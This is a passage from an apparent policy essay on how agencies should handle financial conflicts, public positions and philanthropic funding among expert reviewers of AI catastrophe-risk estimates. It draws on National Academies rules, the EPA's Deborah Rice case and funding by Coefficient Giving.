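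The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak rules instead. Some pointed to the EU's AI Act, where companies had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. A company that sought looser rules in Europe could still welcome a federal rule that hurt its rivals more than itself, and different developers could want different things. An agency should therefore ask how the rule in question would affect each reviewer's company before guessing which way that reviewer might be biased.

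An estimate also leaves more room for bias than a vote does. A small bias may not change a no to a yes, but it can easily change 1% to 2%. In this respect the coin-jar study is a closer match than the FDA votes, because its advisers also gave a number. But the researchers could count the coins afterwards, and nobody can check a probability of catastrophe that way.

None of this research compares AI risk estimates by the estimator's employer or funder. The 2022 forecasting tournament grouped participants by expertise instead. The drug studies were possible because the FDA had publicly recorded thousands of votes and the voters' financial ties. Even with that record, Lurie and colleagues had too few usable meetings to measure the effect of ties to sponsors. A single AI panel would have too few members to reveal a bias of the size Pham-Kanter found.

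### A recount with seven estimates

An agency could still repeat Lurie's recount on its own panel to see how much its estimate depends on experts with ties. Suppose seven experts estimate the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, for a median of 2%. Three of them have ties to frontier developers, and the agency recalculates the median without those three. The table shows the new median depending on which three have ties, and the invented rule's benefit at each median, valuing a life at $13 million.

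| Experts removed | Estimates left | Median | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All seven | 2% | $26 billion |
| The three highest | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 0.75% | $9.75 billion |
| The three lowest | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 7.5% | $97.5 billion |
| The lowest, middle and highest | 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 3% | $39 billion |

The median without the three tied experts could be 0.75% or 7.5%. But the $5 billion rule breaks even at about 0.38%, so it passes in every row, and the agency could say publicly that its decision did not depend on those experts. A $15 billion rule would break even at about 1.15%, so it would pass with all seven experts but fail without the three who gave the highest estimates. The agency would then have to decide whether to trust those three.

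The recount cannot show why the experts with financial ties differ from the others. If they gave the three lowest estimates, their employers might have influenced them, or people who think AI is safe might be more willing to work for developers. If they gave the three highest, they might want rules that hurt their employers' rivals, or they might have seen something alarming in an unreleased model. In that last case, removing them for bias would remove the best-informed people on the panel. A critic could explain either pattern by self-interest, so neither is good evidence of it.

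Chance alone could also produce a large change. There are 35 ways to remove three experts from seven, and eight of them give a median of either 0.75% or 7.5%. An agency that removed three experts at random would get one of those extremes almost a quarter of the time.

A small change would not prove that the ties were harmless. In the last row the median moves only from 2% to 3%, but the tied experts include both the most and the least worried people on the panel, and each could be biased. The three tied experts might also have persuaded their colleagues during the discussion, and deleting their figures would not undo that. The agency could at least limit this influence by collecting every expert's estimate in writing before the panel first met.

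## Whether public positions and philanthropic funding compromise a reviewer

Many of the best-qualified reviewers of an AI catastrophe risk estimate have no stake in an AI developer but have said publicly how dangerous they think AI is. Others are paid from grants by donors who worry about that risk. The National Academies' policy treats both more leniently than company money, and critics on each side of the AI debate think it is too lenient toward the other side.

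### How the policy separates bias from conflict

Under the National Academies' 2003 policy, a conflict of interest is ordinarily financial, while bias ordinarily comes from views that are "largely intellectually motivated" or from close association with a group or a point of view. The Academies list testimony, speeches, interviews, articles and books as ways people become committed to a fixed position. They usually respond to bias by appointing other members with different views, and they consider it "often necessary" to appoint people with potentially biasing backgrounds, because the committee might not be competent otherwise.

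The National Academies' *Our Study Process*, a guide for the public, says that committee members "are expected to have points of view". Members speak for themselves, not for any organization, and each has the right to publish a dissent.

A scientist's reputation could also count as an interest. The policy's definition covers any "financial or other interest" that could impair objectivity, and a scientist who has told newspapers that the risk is 10% would be embarrassed to endorse 0.1%. But the Academies want conflict rules that work without anyone judging a person's character. An official can look up a shareholding but not how embarrassed a scientist would be to change position. If a published opinion counted as a conflict, nearly every scientist who had written about a subject would have one.

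Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a member who recently wrote an opinion piece on a central issue, or who is an officer of a nonprofit with a public position on it, must tell the other members and can then take part fully. This version governs only the boards that oversee the Academies' work, but an agency could borrow the rule when it adapts the 2003 policy.

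### Signatories, campaigners and skeptics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A signature might indicate bias, but only weakly, because the statement gives no probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% could consistently sign it. The rule in the invented example breaks even at about 0.38%, so a signature does not show whether a reviewer's estimate is above or below that figure.

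The October 2025 call organized by the Future of Life Institute went further. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This is a position on policy, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) excludes from a reviewer's job. A developer would still object that a signatory wants rules for the industry and knows that a high estimate would make them more likely.

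Under the Academies' policy, she would ordinarily be considered possibly biased but could still serve, unless she seemed "totally committed" to her view and closed to contrary evidence. By signing, she accepted that scientific agreement could remove one ground for the ban, which is some evidence that she is not totally committed. The agency would want at least one other reviewer who thinks a ban is unnecessary.

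The president of the Future of Life Institute might have a conflict of interest, like the society president in the Academies' example. A president has a duty to advance the organization's cause and could hardly sign a review that undercut its main campaign. Few developers would be persuaded if she replied that campaigning for a ban is a different issue from reviewing a probability. The conflict would end when she left office, though she might still be biased. The same reasoning would apply to the head of a trade association for AI companies.

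The same standard applies to a prominent skeptic as to a signatory. Yann LeCun has dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years, and his certainty is as much a fixed position as Hinton's alarm. He has left Meta to start his own AI company, so an agency would also have to ask whether the rule could affect that company.

### A reviewer removed for her testimony

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once removed a reviewer because of her public position. In February 2007 the toxicologist Deborah Rice chaired a panel reviewing the agency's draft safety levels for a family of flame retardants. PBS reports that she had testified to Maine's legislature that month in favor of banning one of them, deca. The next day the panel's organizers asked members whether any of their information had changed, and she answered "No changes".

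That May the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, asked the EPA to remove her for bias. According to Chemistry World's *Letters reveal ACC pushed for 'biased' chairwoman of scientific panel to go*, the agency removed her in August and deleted her name and all her comments from the panel's report, including those on the three chemicals she had not testified about. A House committee investigated. EWG's *Caving to Industry Pressure, EPA Fires Chair of Chemical Panel* accused the agency of a double standard for leaving dozens of scientists with direct ties to the chemical industry on its panels. EWG is not neutral, since it campaigns against such chemicals.

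Under the Academies' policy, Rice's testimony would ordinarily have been a possible bias for the EPA to balance. The industry's best argument was probably her reported remark that there was "no question in her mind" about eliminating deca, which sounds as if she had made up her mind. But she was talking about a ban, which she told Congress the document under review did not consider. By removing her after the review, the EPA also discarded her technical comments without deciding whether they were correct.

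An AI company that disliked a panel's report could search the reviewers' interviews and podcasts for a similar statement. An agency could protect itself by asking candidates specifically about their testimony and public statements, publishing the answers, and settling any objections before the panel meets.

### When a reviewer has already named a number

Evan Hubinger, the senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%, leads the company's work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He posted the figure in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The computer scientist Cal Newport, who was appalled by the post, quotes Hubinger as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

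Hubinger's job would give him a conflict as an outside reviewer whatever he had said. Coxon shares his opinion but has left Anthropic. He told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. If he kept no shares from his earlier job at OpenAI, he could review the estimate, even though he has accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Because the conflict rules don't address the opinion the two men share, an agency worried about it would have to balance the reviewers' views.

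People who would accept such reviewers argue that a stated probability is a professional judgment, and that agencies pick reviewers for their judgment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. An expert who has never published a figure probably still has one in mind. If the agency excluded experts who had published theirs, it would be left with reviewers whose opinions it did not know and so could not balance.

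The objection is that a publicly stated estimate is hard to take back. If Hubinger reviewed the agency's 1% and called it reasonable, reporters would ask whether he had abandoned his own 10%. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years must think a disaster that kills a million or more people is at least as likely. If the agency's 1% covered such a disaster over the same ten years, he would have to believe it was at least ten times too low before he read the draft. A skeptic who had publicly said 0.01% would be just as committed in the other direction. Judging by the 2022 forecasting tournament, neither would be easy to persuade.

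Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) offers a milder reading, in which a 10% estimate from inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If Hubinger's figure is shorthand of this kind, he would be easier to persuade, but there would be less reason to treat the figure as a scientific judgment, because it would not come from an analysis that other reviewers could check.

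The objection doesn't apply to checking whether the agency multiplied its probabilities correctly, but a reviewer's reputation matters a great deal when she judges whether a 10% chance of escape from human control is reasonable. An agency could ask every candidate to describe in writing what evidence would raise or lower their estimate tenfold. A candidate who could think of nothing would come close to the Academies' description of total commitment, and the panel could test the other answers.

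Excluding everyone with a public position would rule out many potential reviewers from frontier developers. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of these companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan puts the number above 1,300. A ban on public positions would disqualify these employees even after they left their companies and sold their shares.

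### Finding the middle

Published estimates of AI catastrophe risk differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, so a balanced panel is harder to picture than when experts disagree about whether a chemical is safe at five parts per billion or ten. The Academies promise only that relevant views will be reasonably balanced in their own judgment, and they have no formula for it.

Suppose an agency has appointed a skeptic and a worried expert and wants a third reviewer from the middle. It could define the middle as the ordinary average of their two estimates or as the geometric mean, which is larger than the low estimate by the same factor as it is smaller than the high one.

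| Low estimate | High estimate | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 5.01% | 0.32% |
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.06% | 1.55% |

The last row uses the figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's "skeptical" and "concerned" groups. In the second row, the ordinary average of about 5% would give the invented rule a benefit of $65 billion, while the geometric mean of 0.32% would give it $4.1 billion, less than its $5 billion cost. Replacing a skeptic at 0.1% with one at 0.01% barely changes the ordinary average but cuts the geometric mean by two thirds, so the choice of skeptic can decide the result if the agency uses the geometric mean.

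Polling experts does not settle which position is neutral either. A reviewer who puts the risk at 1% looks complacent compared with the machine learning researchers in the 2022 survey and alarmist compared with the superforecasters in that year's tournament, who gave extinction a 0.38% chance by 2100. Some experts, such as the RAND researchers who declined to give a probability for AI, cannot be compared this way. The Bulletin calls for a range of "respected" scientific views, which leaves the agency to decide whose respect counts.

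A review needs a capable critic for each disputed step, so it makes more sense to balance the panel on those steps than on the total. The agency does not need a midpoint, because it does not ask peer reviewers to vote on a number. Rice's panel, for example, did not have to agree on anything.

The agency gets its 1% by multiplying a 50% chance of dangerous models, a 10% chance of escape and a 20% chance of a million deaths. One skeptic might accept everything except the first figure and put it at 5%. Another might accept everything except the second and put it at 1%. Both arrive at 0.1%, but they would dispute different parts of the draft. A panel with two skeptics of the first kind would look balanced if judged by its members' overall estimates, but it might never question the chance of escape.

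### How much of the field one funder supports

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, co-founded it. Its largest funding partner is their foundation, Good Ventures, through which they have given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

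Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year.

Coefficient Giving does not publish its share of AI safety philanthropy as a percentage. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share" of that philanthropy, and includes enough information for a rough calculation. Donors gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates was 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That puts AI safety giving at $450 million to $750 million, of which Coefficient Giving's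 $168 million is 22% to 37%. The share would be higher if the $168 million leaves out some grants for policy work.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article critical of Coefficient Giving, puts the funder's share of AI safety funding since 2017 at 30% to 40%. That percentage deserves less weight because the article first describes the $336 million behind it as AI safety grants, then as the funder's giving to all causes since 2011. The funder's more recent share is unclear. Its 2026 commitments will exceed its own estimate of the whole field's funding in 2024, but other donors have probably been giving more too.

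For an individual reviewer, her employer's dependence on a funder matters more than the field's. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Redwood's revenue was $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter. The tax filing does not name the donors, but a drop that large shows how much a small laboratory can depend on a few large grants. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source.

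### The funders' stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake is now worth billions of dollars, and their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

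This does not show outsiders whether the nonprofit behind a reviewer's grant also owns part of a company the rule would bind. An ethics official would have to ask, because section 208 would treat the shares as a conflict of interest for the nonprofit's employees, but not for a university researcher with its grant.

The direct financial effect would be small. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a $1 billion cost would be about 0.07% of its value, or roughly $3.3 million on a $5 billion stake.

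Critics worry as much about personal ties as about the shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced any grants, but argued that no mechanism existed to prevent such influence.

### Whether concentrated funding selects for one view

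Critics can argue that funding skews the pool of reviewers even if no one was bribed or pressured. Coefficient Giving has long believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it funds people who want to work on that problem. A researcher who concludes that the danger is negligible has little reason to apply. After some years, most people who have studied AI catastrophe full time will be those who found it plausible at the start, and an agency looking for independent specialists will find mostly them. In the newsletter, the founder of a small AI safety project, whose $1 million request Coefficient Giving had declined, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them."

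Other critics suspect the opposite bias: that money from people with ties to Anthropic favors research that lets the company carry on, and that grantees will be gentler on Anthropic than on its rivals. Both accusations could be true of different grantees, in which case an agency could not correct for them by moving an estimate in one direction.

A researcher can face objections to both philanthropic and company money. In 2023 Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* questioned Bengio's place on a British government body partly because his Montreal institute had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. It also noted that Open Philanthropy had given the institute $2.4 million.

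Defenders reply that a grant without conditions leaves a researcher free to reach any conclusion, and some of the evidence supports them. The Forecasting Research Institute received more than $10 million in grants recommended by Open Philanthropy and published superforecasters' extinction estimates far below those of AI experts. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores companies on their safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, yet it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranked first, so a suspicious reader could see the scores as evidence of either independence or bias.

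A researcher may have complete independence after receiving a grant and still owe her position to a funder who chose her for views she already held. One could test for this selection by comparing the earlier views of successful and rejected applicants, but Coefficient Giving would have to release the list of those it rejected.

### Philanthropic grants and federal grants

The Bulletin's lenient treatment of competitive federal grants only partly fits philanthropy. The Office of Management and Budget is lenient about these grants because a scientist who proposes her own hypothesis has a "buffer" between herself and the agency. Research universities had feared that an earlier draft would exclude the best scientists because of their funding, but their association, COGR, wrote that the revised version fully resolved this concern.

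Coefficient Giving's recent practice often looks more like the jointly designed studies that OMB trusts less. A typical grant needs the approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking with a mathematician, the funder approved $10 million to help them set up an institute. Its staff encourage grantees to propose bigger plans and help create organizations they think should exist. The funder defends this as a response to rapid AI progress, but it has given up much of the distance from grantees that OMB relies on.

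The distance also matters less here because OMB was concerned that scientists might defer to the agency whose document they were reviewing, and Coefficient Giving would neither write the estimate nor be a company subject to the rule. Its grantees have little reason to please the agency. The remaining problem is balance, which an agency can manage by asking each candidate what share of their salary or laboratory budget comes from a single donor and limiting how many reviewers share the same donor.

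Without a limit, reviewers would often share a funder. If 30% of the qualified specialists outside the companies depended on the same funder, a panel of six chosen at random from them would include three or more of its grantees about a quarter of the time. A grant competition run by a federal agency would not always remove the overlap, since Open Philanthropy was a partner in the National Science Foundation's $10.9 million program on AI safety.

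Company money and philanthropy will soon be harder to tell apart. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its listing valuation, into a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion. Suppose the fund gave a professor an unrestricted grant to study AI risk. If the rule cost Anthropic $1 billion, the fund would lose about $50 million in value, too little to threaten her grant, so under the Academies' test she would probably have no conflict. Yet the money for her research would come from shares in a company that the rule would bind. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so agencies have a few months to decide how to treat such grants before much of that money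 arrives.
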